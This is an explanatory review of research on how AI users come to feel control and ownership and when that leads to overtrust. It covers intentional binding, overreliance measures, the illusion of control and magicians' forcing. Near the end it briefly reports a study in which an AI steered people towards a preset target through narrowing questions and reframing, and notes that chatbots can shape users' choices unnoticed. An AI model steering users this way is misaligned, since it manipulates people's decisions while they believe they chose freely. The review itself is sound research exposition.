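# How users come to feel control and ownership over AI systems, and when this leads to overtrust

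## What control, ownership, engagement and overtrust mean

People who use AI systems often come to feel that they direct the system and that its output is theirs. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction try to explain where these feelings come from and how they affect what people do next. Much of their interest comes from a worry about overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. People may be prone to this when they feel in charge of a system or have shaped it to their own taste. The worry is hard to test, partly because everyday words have several meanings. "Control" can mean the power to change a result or the feeling of having that power, and "trust" can mean an opinion or an act.

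An example helps to distinguish control, ownership, engagement and overtrust. An analyst at a housing charity needs a two-page report on rent arrears. She sets a chatbot's tone to "formal" in its settings, types a prompt listing what the report should cover, and gets a draft. She rewrites two sentences and emails the report to her director under her own name, with a wrong figure in the text she didn't change.

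### Control and the feeling of control

In psychology, the *sense of agency* is the experience of causing an event through one's own action. It has two forms. The *feeling of agency* is immediate and unreflective, and experimenters measure it indirectly, for instance through intentional binding, a change in the perceived time between an action and its effect. The *judgement of agency* is the considered belief the analyst forms afterwards, for example when her director asks who put the report together.

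*Perceived control* is how much influence the analyst believes she has over the chatbot, and *actual control* is how much her choices change what it does. The tone setting changes the wording but may not make the figures more accurate. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) lists things users cannot control at all, including content policies, the design of a chatbot's memory and updates to the underlying model. It also notes that a provider can change the model without telling users, who then never learn why the exchange feels different. If the analyst thinks her settings and careful instruction govern accuracy as well as style, she has an *illusion of control*, meaning that her perceived control exceeds her actual control.

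*Interactivity* is the degree to which a system lets users act on it and responds to what they do. The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar has built a theory of media effects around it. *Engagement* is the user's state of attention and involvement during use. Researchers measure it either by questionnaire or by behaviour such as time spent, and the two measures can disagree. For example, someone who spends forty minutes struggling with a bad draft looks highly engaged in a usage log but might report very little engagement on a questionnaire.

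*Customisation* is tailoring that users do themselves, as when the analyst sets the tone. Marathe and Sundar (2011), in *What drives customization?*, apply the word to changes in both the look and the functions of an interface, and ask whether people customise for the feeling of control or because the result reflects who they are. *Personalisation* is tailoring that the system does using information about the user, as when a chatbot picks up housing-sector vocabulary from the analyst's earlier conversations. A news report on earlier work by the same two researchers, *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010), makes a similar distinction and describes customisation as the more proactive practice. But Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, also call it customisation when a university puts its own branding on a bought-in chatbot,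 even though the students who use it have no part in that choice.

*Perceived personalisation* is the user's belief that an output was made for them. This belief can be false. For example, the analyst may think a stock paragraph about arrears was written for her because it happens to suit the charity.

### What makes a thing feel like one's own

In an early working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova define *psychological ownership* as the state in which a person feels that a thing, or a piece of it, is theirs. The feeling does not depend on legal title, and the thing need not be physical. In one of their examples, from research on young children, a child who heard a nursery rhyme first would treat it as personal property that others needed permission to sing.

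*The State of Psychological Ownership*, by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, attributes the feeling of ownership to three motives: the wish to have an effect on one's surroundings, the need for an identity, and the need for a place to dwell. It also describes three routes by which people come to feel ownership.

- **Control.** The more a person can do with a thing, the more it feels like theirs. The analyst can redirect the draft, cut it or throw it away.
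- **Intimate knowledge.** People come to own what they know closely. She has skimmed the report and could not say where the wrong figure came from.
- **Investment of self.** Time, effort and ideas that go into a thing tie it to the person who spent them. She put in one instruction and two sentences.

On this account, her report scores well on control and poorly on the rest, so she should feel some ownership, though less than if she had written every line. Ownership also differs from liking or agreement. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimized but Unowned*, a study of personal goals, that a goal can fit someone's values and still feel imposed, while a dull goal they wrote themselves can feel entirely theirs.

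*Authorship* is a claim made to other people. The analyst claims it by sending the report under her own name, whether or not she feels the report is hers. In earlier writing experiments that Chi and colleagues summarise, people often did not feel that they owned AI-generated text, yet still did not declare the AI's part in it. A study that records only whose name is on a text therefore does not measure ownership.

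### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from research on older kinds of automation, such as autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour: acting on what the system produces. Lee and See place intention between trust and reliance, and practical constraints can stop people from acting as they intend. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, and an analyst may doubt a chatbot's figures but send them anyway because the board meets in ten minutes.

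*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

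A user's trust in a system can be about right on average but wrong for particular tasks, so Lee and See add two qualities of trust. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. *Specificity* is whether users trust particular functions at particular times or the system as a whole. If a chatbot writes clean prose but gets one statistic in five wrong, a user with one overall opinion of it will trust the statistics too much and perhaps the prose too little.

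A rise in trust does not by itself show overtrust, because a score of 5.8 on a seven-point trust questionnaire does not correspond to any particular level of accuracy. Suppose a settings panel raises the average score from 4.9 to 5.8 while the system's accuracy stays the same. Users may now trust the system more than its accuracy warrants, or they may have trusted it too little before and moved closer to the right level. To tell which, researchers have to look at what users do with correct and incorrect outputs.

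### Counting overreliance

*Overreliance*, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress, is an act and not a feeling. The simplest measures of it and of its opposite are two fractions:

Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers the user accepts, is 16/20, or 80%. Underreliance, the share of right answers the user rejects, is 4/80, or 5%.

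If the system now gains a settings panel with sliders for tone and length, it still gets 80 answers right and the user still accepts 76 of them, but the user accepts 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Overreliance rises to 18/20, or 90%, and underreliance stays at 5%. The answers are no worse, so the change is in how the user treats them. Two extra acceptances from one person could easily be chance, so a real experiment needs many people with the panel and many without. Such an effect is plausible because, according to Hannig and colleagues, people judge a system's trustworthiness from whatever cues they can see, and some of those cues, such as a logo, have no bearing on how well it performs.

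Overall accuracy would barely reflect the harm. If the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the user makes 80 correct decisions without the panel (76 + 4) and 78 with it. A user who accepted every answer would also make 80 correct decisions, with an overreliance of 100%.

The two fractions don't measure whether the system changed the user's mind. In some of the 16 wrong acceptances, the user may already have believed the same wrong thing. Many experimenters therefore ask the user for an answer before showing the system's, then let the user revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on what to count. Ten used the plain view of overreliance and underreliance, ten used measures based on the user's first answer, and two used a third scheme based on whether the technology's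 influence helped or harmed.

The choice matters a good deal. Suppose that on the 20 wrong outputs, the user without the panel had already given the same wrong answer 6 times, switched to the AI's answer 10 times and kept their own answer 4 times. On the 80 right outputs, the user had already given the right answer 50 times, switched to it 26 times and kept a wrong answer 4 times. The same behaviour then yields three sets of figures.

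| What goes in the denominator | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong outputs; all right outputs | 16/20 = 80% | 4/80 = 5% |
| The same, but only where the user first disagreed | 10/14 = 71% | 4/30 = 13% |
| All first disagreements together, a formula in Raees and Papangelis | 10/44 = 23% | 4/44 = 9% |

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) use the method in the middle row and separately ask users, after every problem, to rate their trust in the system from 0 to 10. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both studies counted in the same way. Here, overreliance and underreliance mean the plain fractions in the first row, except where a note explains a study's own method.

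None of these counts shows whether a person was careless. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) objects that outcome measures in general cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. For example, the invented user's first answers were right 64 times out of 100, and the system's were right 80 times. For a user with no way to check the answers, deferring to the system was a sensible policy, but it still produced a high overreliance score.

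The analyst's report is even harder to score, because she never accepted or rejected it as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that reliance on a chatbot can vary by word, sentence or topic within a single output, and can build up over several turns. They suggest comparing the draft with the final text, for example by edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. A small distance would show that the analyst kept nearly everything, but not whether she kept an error. To measure that, an experimenter has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them.

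### Two statistics

Experiments on AI users often report their results as a *standardised difference*, or d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people who write long prompts rate their ownership of a text at 4.6 out of 7, people who write short ones rate it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Chi and colleagues report a d of 1.38, which is very large, for how much less ownership people feel when a language model writes their goals. Dividing by the standard deviation lets readers compare studies that use different questionnaires, but d does not show whether a difference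 matters in practice.

Researchers use *mediation* analysis to test whether one thing affects another through a third. Suppose a settings panel raises trust by 0.5 points, and researchers want to know whether it does so by raising felt control. They first estimate how much the panel raises felt control, say 0.8 points, and then how much trust rises with each point of felt control among people in the same condition, say 0.5 points. The product, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, is the indirect effect, and the remaining 0.1 is the direct effect. Researchers call the mediation full when the direct effect is too small to distinguish from zero, and partial otherwise.

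Mediation results are often less certain than they seem. Experimenters can randomly assign which users get the panel, but they usually only measure felt control. People who like gadgets may both feel more in control and trust the system more, in which case the estimated effect of felt control on trust would include the effect of their enthusiasm.

### The chain of claims

The worry about control and overtrust is that instructing, correcting or customising a system makes people feel in control, that this feeling makes the result feel like theirs, and that this sense of ownership raises their trust, which leads them to accept more wrong outputs.

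Pierce and colleagues' theory supports the second link, although control is only one of the three routes to ownership it describes. The last link has some direct support. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted 26% of the system's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The experimenters observed these differences in trust rather than assigning them.

The link from ownership to trust seems the weakest in theory, because people can feel ownership of one thing and trust in another. An analyst who drafts a report with a chatbot may feel that the report is hers, while the trust in question is trust in the chatbot. Pierce and colleagues also give reasons to predict that ownership could either raise or lower trust. They cite research in which people rated things they owned more favourably than similar things they did not, a tendency that would make the analyst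 lenient towards the draft. They also expect owners to take on more responsibility, which would lead her to check the figures.

Even if every link in the chain holds, the overall effect may be small. If a change of one standard deviation at each step changed the next by 0.3 standard deviations, and there were no other paths, the effect of interaction on overreliance would be 0.3 to the fourth power, or about 0.008 standard deviations. Interaction could also lead to overreliance without the steps in between. An analyst who has spent her hour on tone and wording may have no time left to check the figures, however she feels about the chatbot.

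## How giving an instruction produces a sense of control

A housing analyst who prompts a language model to write a report may feel that she made the report happen, even though she typed only the prompt. This feeling is the suspected first step toward overtrust. Psychologists have mostly studied it with much simpler events, such as a key press followed by a beep. They disagree about whether it comes from the brain's control of movement or from a more general tendency to infer causes.

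### How people come to feel "I did that"

On the *comparator* account, the brain predicts the sensory results of each movement and compares this prediction with what the senses register. A match produces the feeling of having made the movement, and a mismatch weakens that feeling. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes an experiment in which people moved one hand and two linked robot arms passed the movement on to their other palm. The touch felt stronger the more its timing or direction differed from the movement, which suggests that the brain normally dampens sensations it has predicted.

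This account fits light switches and piano keys. It fits prompting less well, because the analyst can predict that text will appear and roughly what it will be about, but not the model's sentences.

Being able to choose an action easily also increases the sense of control, even before any feedback arrives. Toida cites experiments by Sidarus and colleagues in which people felt more agency when they selected an action smoothly, whatever happened afterwards. If the same holds for chatbots, the analyst could feel more in control when she accepts a suggested prompt with one click, even though she contributes less. This is a guess, since the experiments did not involve chatbots.

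The main rival to the comparator account treats the feeling as an inference about causes. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, propose that people feel they willed an event when three conditions hold:

- **Priority.** The thought of the event comes shortly before it.
- **Consistency.** The event fits the thought.
- **Exclusivity.** No other cause is obvious.

If someone looks at a tree branch on a windless day, thinks that it is about to move, and then sees it move, they will begin to feel responsible if this happens twice. The feeling would not arise if the branch moved before the thought, if something else moved instead, or if a lumberjack was visibly shaking the tree. In an experiment, people who thought about an action just before the experimenters forced it on them could come to believe that they had intended it.

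Wegner and Wheatley say little is known about the timing. They estimate that a thought must come within about 3 seconds of the event, based on how long the mind stays on one thing, or within 30 seconds at most, based on short-term memory. A chatbot that replies in two seconds is well within both limits, but a system that works on a task for an hour is far outside them unless the user rereads her instruction as the result comes in. Exclusivity is a problem in both cases because the AI is an obvious rival cause. Their theory therefore gives a mixed prediction for prompting, because the analyst's thought came first and the draft fits it, but she knows that something else wrote the draft.

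Many researchers now think the brain combines several kinds of evidence, including success, to produce the sense of agency. Toida cites experiments from 2026 in which failing to reach a goal lowered this sense considerably. A capable assistant could therefore raise a user's sense of agency by getting the job done, but also lower it by doing so much of the work.

### Measuring the feeling in milliseconds

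Experimenters study the immediate feeling of agency, rather than the later judgement, using intentional binding, in which people tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment by Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) that started this research. Participants watched a clock hand, pressed a button and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They judged the press to be later, and the tone earlier, than when each occurred alone. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the hand twitch instead, these shifts reversed.

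The size of the shift varies with the kind of action. In a version that Coyle, Moore and colleagues report in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, 18 people perceived the 250 ms interval as about 207 ms when they pressed a button and about 141 ms when they tapped their own forearm.

The clock method is slow and requires participants to watch a clock, so studies of computer use often use *interval estimation* instead. Participants estimate the delay between two events in milliseconds, and the delay varies from trial to trial. The invented figures below are for one person who either presses a key and hears a tone, or hears two tones and does nothing.

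| Real delay | Estimate after pressing the key | Estimate between two tones |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 170 ms | 210 ms |
| 400 ms | 340 ms | 390 ms |
| 600 ms | 510 ms | 570 ms |
| Average error | −60 ms | −10 ms |

The binding effect here is 50 ms, the difference between the two averages. The −60 ms alone would be weak evidence of binding, because people misjudge short delays even when they have not acted. The result depends heavily on the comparison condition, and much of the dispute about binding is over which comparison is fair.

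### Binding without intention

Binding also occurs when nobody intends anything, which suggests that it doesn't measure the feeling of agency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time* reports an experiment in which Marc Buehner had people predict when a light would flash. They expected the flash earlier when they pressed a button themselves than when a signal light came before it, and just as early when a machine pressed the button. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which participants saw a virtual hand press a button and felt the touch on their own finger without having moved. Binding was no weaker than when they moved themselves.

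Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, separated intention from movement. Participants pressed a key when they chose, let an experimenter push their finger down on it, or heard a tone and did nothing. A tone followed each of these events after 150, 450 or 750 ms. On average, the 43 participants estimated the delay at 287 ms after their own press, 303 ms after the pushed press and 336 ms between two tones. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against one. For the 16 ms difference between the two kinds of press, the Bayes factor was 0.82, which is not substantial evidence either way.

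Kong and colleagues then had 43 people switch on a virtual light bulb. The felt delay averaged 245 ms for a voluntary press, 238 ms for a pushed one and 274 ms when the bulb lit by itself. The Bayes factor for voluntary against pushed presses was 0.15, so in this version a finger movement shortened the felt delay whether or not the person intended it. The real delays averaged 450 ms in both experiments. Participants underestimated even the gap between two tones by more than 100 ms, so underestimating a delay is not evidence of agency without a comparison.

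Other results suggest that intention does matter. Wiesing and Zimmermann objected that participants in the virtual-hand experiment had drifted towards middling estimates, which could hide a difference. They presented each delay in its own block of trials, found that active presses shortened estimates more than passive ones did, and could not reproduce the earlier finding. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020), a study of children and adults, found that estimates were shortest when participants caused the event themselves, longer when an experimenter caused it, and longest when the events were unrelated. Intention may add something, but probably not much. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) notes that the effect of intention is rather small in the studies that find one.

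To reconcile these results, Hoerl and colleagues argue that binding may reflect a belief that one event caused another, and that acting oneself can strengthen this belief. Someone who chooses when to press, and hears a tone every time, has good evidence that the press causes the tone. Consistent with this, *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024) cites an experiment in which binding disappeared once people believed that the two events were unconnected.

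If Hoerl and colleagues are right, binding still shows how strongly people link two events as cause and effect, without requiring them to reflect on the link. Experimenters can use it to compare conditions that involve the same bodily movement, but it is weak evidence about agency when only one condition includes a movement. It is also an imperfect test of the comparator account, since *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) found that binding did not depend on the brain's predictions about movement.

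### Telling a computer what to do

Most of these experiments involve one person and one effect, but an instruction also requires someone or something else to carry it out. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied this step with pairs of people. A leader pressed a key, which set off a tone. When the follower heard it, they pressed a second key, which set off another tone. Leaders judged the gap between the first tone and the follower's press to be shorter than followers did, a sign that leaders felt some agency over what the follower did. Neither leaders nor followers showed binding for the second tone.

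*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments in which a computer, instead of a person, followed the instructions. In one, participants pressed a key and heard a beep, then a synthetic voice called out a direction and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the rounds, participants chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated it. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the voice called out a random direction. After each round, they estimated one of the three delays between these events.

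The 35 people in the analysis underestimated the delay between key press and beep, estimated the delay between beep and voice about correctly, and overestimated the delay between voice and movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates. The result for the voice, the computer's response to the instruction, was hard to interpret. Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the design: the beep came between the instruction and the response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

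They therefore turned the task into a game. Participants steered a ghost left or right to win or lose 10 points, and the computer's voice now responded directly to the key press. The arrow keys again let participants choose, while the space bar produced a random direction. Besides estimating delays, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost's movement. The analysis covered 47 people, who chose the winning direction in over 99% of the rounds in which they had a choice.

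The average error was −41.9 ms for the delay between key press and voice, which differed clearly from zero (p = .006), and +30.6 ms for the delay between voice and movement, which did not (p = .059). As before, choosing the direction made no difference to the felt delays, but it greatly changed the ratings. Participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement after pressing an arrow key, and mostly judged that they had not after pressing the space bar. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome, yet judged that they had caused that outcome when it was meaningful and their command was specific.

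The claim about immediate feelings is the less secure part of this conclusion. The delay that felt short began with the participant's finger, while the other began with the computer's voice. Since Kong and colleagues' pushed key presses also shortened felt delays, finger movement alone might explain the contrast. The two averages also depend on each other. Before analysing the errors, Didion and colleagues removed the part that the length of the delay predicted, which leaves errors that average roughly zero across all trials. A negative average for one delay therefore almost guarantees a positive average for the other. The difference between the two averages is more informative than either alone, and neither measures an absolute amount of agency.

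The ratings are more informative. Participants denied causing the ghost to move even though pressing the space bar did cause it, so they seem to have judged by who chose the direction. Ratings were low even when a random move won points, so winning points was not enough to make participants feel they had caused the move. The claim about meaningful outcomes has less support, because the experiments tested only how specific the command was. Every round of the game had points at stake, and the experiment with the square included no ratings.

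Binding may not track agency in the same way with a computer as with a person. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that, in human pairs, people who reported pressing a shared button intentionally also gave shorter time estimates, but it found no such relation when the partner was a computer.

### When the computer helps

A user who gives an instruction hands over the whole task, but much software takes over only part of it. Coyle and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer to one of two targets while an algorithm drew the pointer towards the nearer one. Hitting a target caused a beep after a delay, and participants estimated how long the delay was.

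| Level of help | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

The only reliable change between neighbouring levels of help was from mild to medium. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed the mild help, but it did not measurably reduce their sense of agency. Their sense of agency fell at the medium level even though the computer almost never mistook which target they wanted. Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, suggests that assistance may have a tipping point and calls for replication. The shift of 26 ms is about a third of the typical spread between participants, and a loss of agency may not fully explain it. A pointer that speeds up on its own reaches the target at a less predictable moment, and predictability also affects binding.

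*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports a flight simulator experiment in which 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, had to steer around other planes. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the next level, the computer chose the heading. At the level after that, the computer also entered the heading, so participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, they just watched. A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked.

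With each increase in automation, participants felt the delay was longer and rated their own causal role lower. Automation clearly affected felt delay at the two longer delays but had no effect at 750 ms. The three levels below full automation all ended with the same button press, so the press cannot explain the differences between them. They differed in how much the person had done beforehand, and Berberian and colleagues infer that choosing and planning contribute to the sense of agency. Within participants, longer felt delays went with lower ratings of causal role (an average correlation of −0.84), although each correlation rests on only four points.

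More assistance seems to reduce people's sense of agency even when they can set the amount themselves. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick and used a dial to adjust how much the robot assisted. More assistance still lowered their sense of agency.

These results complicate the worry about overtrust, which assumes that people using AI feel too much control. Safety researchers have often worried that people feel too little control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) reports a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one reason operators cope badly when automation fails and they have to take over.

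### Agency over the decision, the action and the outcome

Berberian's participants could press the button and see the plane turn without having chosen the heading. A single question about control would not distinguish choosing the heading from pressing the button or making the plane turn. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) separates three levels. *Decision-level agency* is the experience of forming and committing to an intention, *action-level agency* is the experience of moving one's body, and *outcome-level agency* is the experience of causing an effect in the world. Most experiments have measured outcome-level agency, and hardly any have measured decision-level agency.

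A person can have control at one level but not at another. In an example of Toida's, an experimenter tells someone which object to pick up, so the person controls the grasp and its result but did not make the choice. In virtual reality, someone can choose freely but not fully control the movement, because software corrects the path of their virtual hand. Movement may not be necessary for a sense of agency. Kong cites a study in which people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

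None of the experiments above measured the three levels in people prompting a language model. They used key presses, mouse pointers and simulated aircraft, so applying the levels to the housing analyst is an inference.

| Level | What the analyst does | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Settles what the report should argue | Berberian and colleagues: agency fell when the computer chose the heading |
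| Action | Types and sends the prompt | Key-press experiments |
| Outcome | Gets a draft, which her director then acts on | Didion and colleagues: judged agency depended on who chose the direction |

Her sense of agency over typing should be the easiest to predict, because typing is an ordinary voluntary movement. She may also have some immediate feeling of causing the model's first response, as participants in the ghost game seemed to have for the computer's voice. But the delays in these experiments never exceeded 2.25 seconds, and a chatbot can take much longer. She would probably have little immediate feeling of agency over the finished draft. Her considered judgement of her agency over it should depend on her prompt. "Write something about rent arrears" resembles the space bar, since it starts the process but leaves the direction open, while a list of points to cover resembles an arrow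 key.

In the game, an arrow key determined the only outcome that mattered, so participants who said they had caused the result were right. But even a long prompt determines only part of a two-page report. The analyst chose the topics and tone but not the individual figures. If she judges the report as a whole, she may feel that she controlled the figures too. Specific instructions could then give her a false sense of control over the report's accuracy, along with an accurate sense that she shaped the report.

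Agency over the decision is harder to predict. Kong argues that generative AI can influence people while they are still forming an intention. Suppose the chatbot suggests focusing the report on tenants under 30, and the analyst likes the idea and types it in as an instruction. The draft follows her instruction, so two of Wegner and Wheatley's conditions hold, and she may remember the focus as her own choice. Magicians produce a similar effect when they steer a spectator towards a card and the spectator believes the choice was free.

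Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add *friction*, meaning small obstacles that make users stop and think about their part in an outcome. They reason that people who have no immediate feeling of agency will take responsibility only if they reflect. They did not test such a design, and reflection could also lead people to claim too much. Reflection was easy in the ghost game because participants knew whether they had chosen the direction. It would be harder for the analyst, who would have to remember which ideas were hers and notice what she had left to the model. An experiment could test how well people do this by giving everyone the same draft after either a one-line or a detailed prompt. Participants would then answer separate questions about who chose the argument, who wrote the sentences and who determined the figures.

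## When people feel more control than they have

The housing analyst may have an illusion of control over her report's figures. The psychologist Ellen Langer developed this idea in the 1970s through experiments on games of chance. Researchers have since found that some causes of the illusion are weaker than Langer thought, and that people can also underestimate their control.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

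In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as believing one is more likely to succeed than the facts justify. She predicted that people would become overconfident about games of chance that had features of games of skill, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. One study tested competition by having people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous opponent.

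Clark and Wohl (2021) describe the best-known study, in which office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven people chose their card, and the experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card matching one that a chooser had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked people how much they would sell their ticket for. Choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Ten choosers and five of the others at first refused to sell.

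People can ask a high price for a lottery ticket without expecting to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that choosers may have liked the player on their card, or feared the regret of selling a winning ticket they had picked. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to separate these explanations from an illusion of control. In the first seven, people either chose their lottery options or received random ones, and choosers neither felt more likely to win nor bet more money. In one of these experiments, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people given random options rated theirs at 5.45.

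The measures could detect an effect of choice when choice mattered. In another experiment, people bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number from 1 to 6. When all the numbers had the same chance of winning, people who chose their number and people who didn't both bet 18 cents on average. When some numbers had better odds, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20 cents.

Choosers did give higher estimates in four experiments that asked for a percentage. With three identical boxes, one of which held a prize, choosers put their chance of winning at 35.6% and non-choosers at 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues argue that this gap arose because some people already favoured a box and chose it, not because choosing made them more confident. Suppose 80 out of 100 people think the boxes are equally likely to win, while 20 have a hunch that one box has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. If everyone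 chooses, those 20 take their favoured box, and the average estimate is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50 = 36.7%. If a computer assigns the boxes at random, the average is 33.3%, even though people's beliefs about the boxes are the same in both cases.

Klusowski and colleagues compared the probability people gave to the box they each thought most likely to win. If choosing created an illusion of control, people who got to choose should have given a higher probability, but they did not in any of the four experiments. The researchers conclude that choice does not seem to cause an illusion of control.

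This weakens the argument that picking a tone from a menu is enough to make the analyst think the figures are more accurate. But if she already believes that "formal" answers contain fewer errors, the menu lets her act on that belief.

### Frequent success and imperfect estimates

Success can produce an illusion of control even when people don't choose between options. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, covers a 1975 study by Langer and Roth on the order of wins and losses in a game of chance. Eben and colleagues repeated the study online in 2022 and found the same effect, but smaller. In related work, they found that people who won more at the start rated their ability to predict the outcome higher.

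People are especially prone to the illusion when they act often and the result they want is common anyway, because the action and the result then often coincide. Capable chatbots create these conditions. For example, the analyst might add "check your figures" to 40 of her 50 prompts, even though the phrase makes no difference in her case.

| Prompt | Figures right | Figures wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 32 | 8 |
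| Without the phrase | 8 | 2 |

The figures are correct 80% of the time both with the phrase (32 of 40) and without it (8 of 10), so the phrase has no effect. But she has seen correct figures follow it 32 times. To find out that it does nothing, she would have to leave it out more often, which she has little reason to do while she thinks it works.

People also underestimate control when they have a lot of it. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) argues that earlier experiments made the illusion look universal because they studied situations with little or no control. Someone with no control can err only by overestimating it. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) summarises one of the paper's tasks, in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen with varying reliability. People overestimated their control when clicks worked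 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%.

There is some doubt about the data in *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*. In the Many Co-Authors project, Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. On this paper's page, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files. He adds that a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely reproduced its results.

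Gino and colleagues argue that people estimate their control imperfectly but have no general bias towards feeling powerful. If so, the same user could be wrong in both directions. The analyst who overestimates her influence on the figures might also underestimate her influence on the report's structure, which a good outline would change a great deal.

### How magicians steer a free choice

Magicians use a technique called *forcing* to decide which card a spectator ends up with while the spectator feels free to choose. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) tested the "Criss-Cross" force. The spectator cuts the deck anywhere, and the magician lays the bottom pile crosswise on top of the other. After a short distraction, the magician lifts the upper pile and tells the spectator to take the card they cut to. The card underneath is the original top card of the deck, regardless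 of where the spectator cut.

Sixty people took part. For half of them, the experimenter swapped the piles so that they received the card they had really cut to. The other 30 received a forced card, and only 2 of them realised what had happened. Both groups felt about the same control over their card, averaging 46.8 overall on a scale from 0 to 100. The data were 3.8 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

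People could not tell an action that mattered from one that didn't, but the forced group did not necessarily feel fully in control. A score near the middle of the scale seems reasonable, since even people who got the card they cut to could not see what it was. A second experiment found that misdirection played no role, although magicians believe the trick depends on the pause and the distraction. Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that spectators replace a hard question about what caused the outcome with an easier one.

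Toida classifies forces by what the magician manipulates. Each kind has a rough counterpart in software, but the examples in the last column are illustrations, not findings.

| What the magician manipulates | Example | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Placing one card where it is easiest to reach | A default or a highlighted button |
| The link from choice to outcome | The Criss-Cross force | A setting with no connection to the system |
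| The meaning of a response | Deciding afterwards whether the card a spectator points at is kept or discarded | Treating a vague "OK" as consent to a whole plan |

People can feel that they chose freely even when someone steered their choice. Pailhès and Kuhn cite an experiment in which a magician flicked through a deck and showed one card for slightly longer than the rest. When asked to pick a card mentally, 98% of people chose that one, and they reported that their choice felt free. Another technique, in which the magician times the handling of the deck so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers, worked 45% of the time.

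An AI can also steer people through conversation. Toida cites a 2026 study in which an AI used techniques such as narrowing questions and reframing to move people towards a target fixed in advance, but they still reported fairly high agency. A chatbot that asks "Should the report focus on younger tenants or on single parents?" has excluded a report about landlords, and the analyst may not notice because she answered the question herself.

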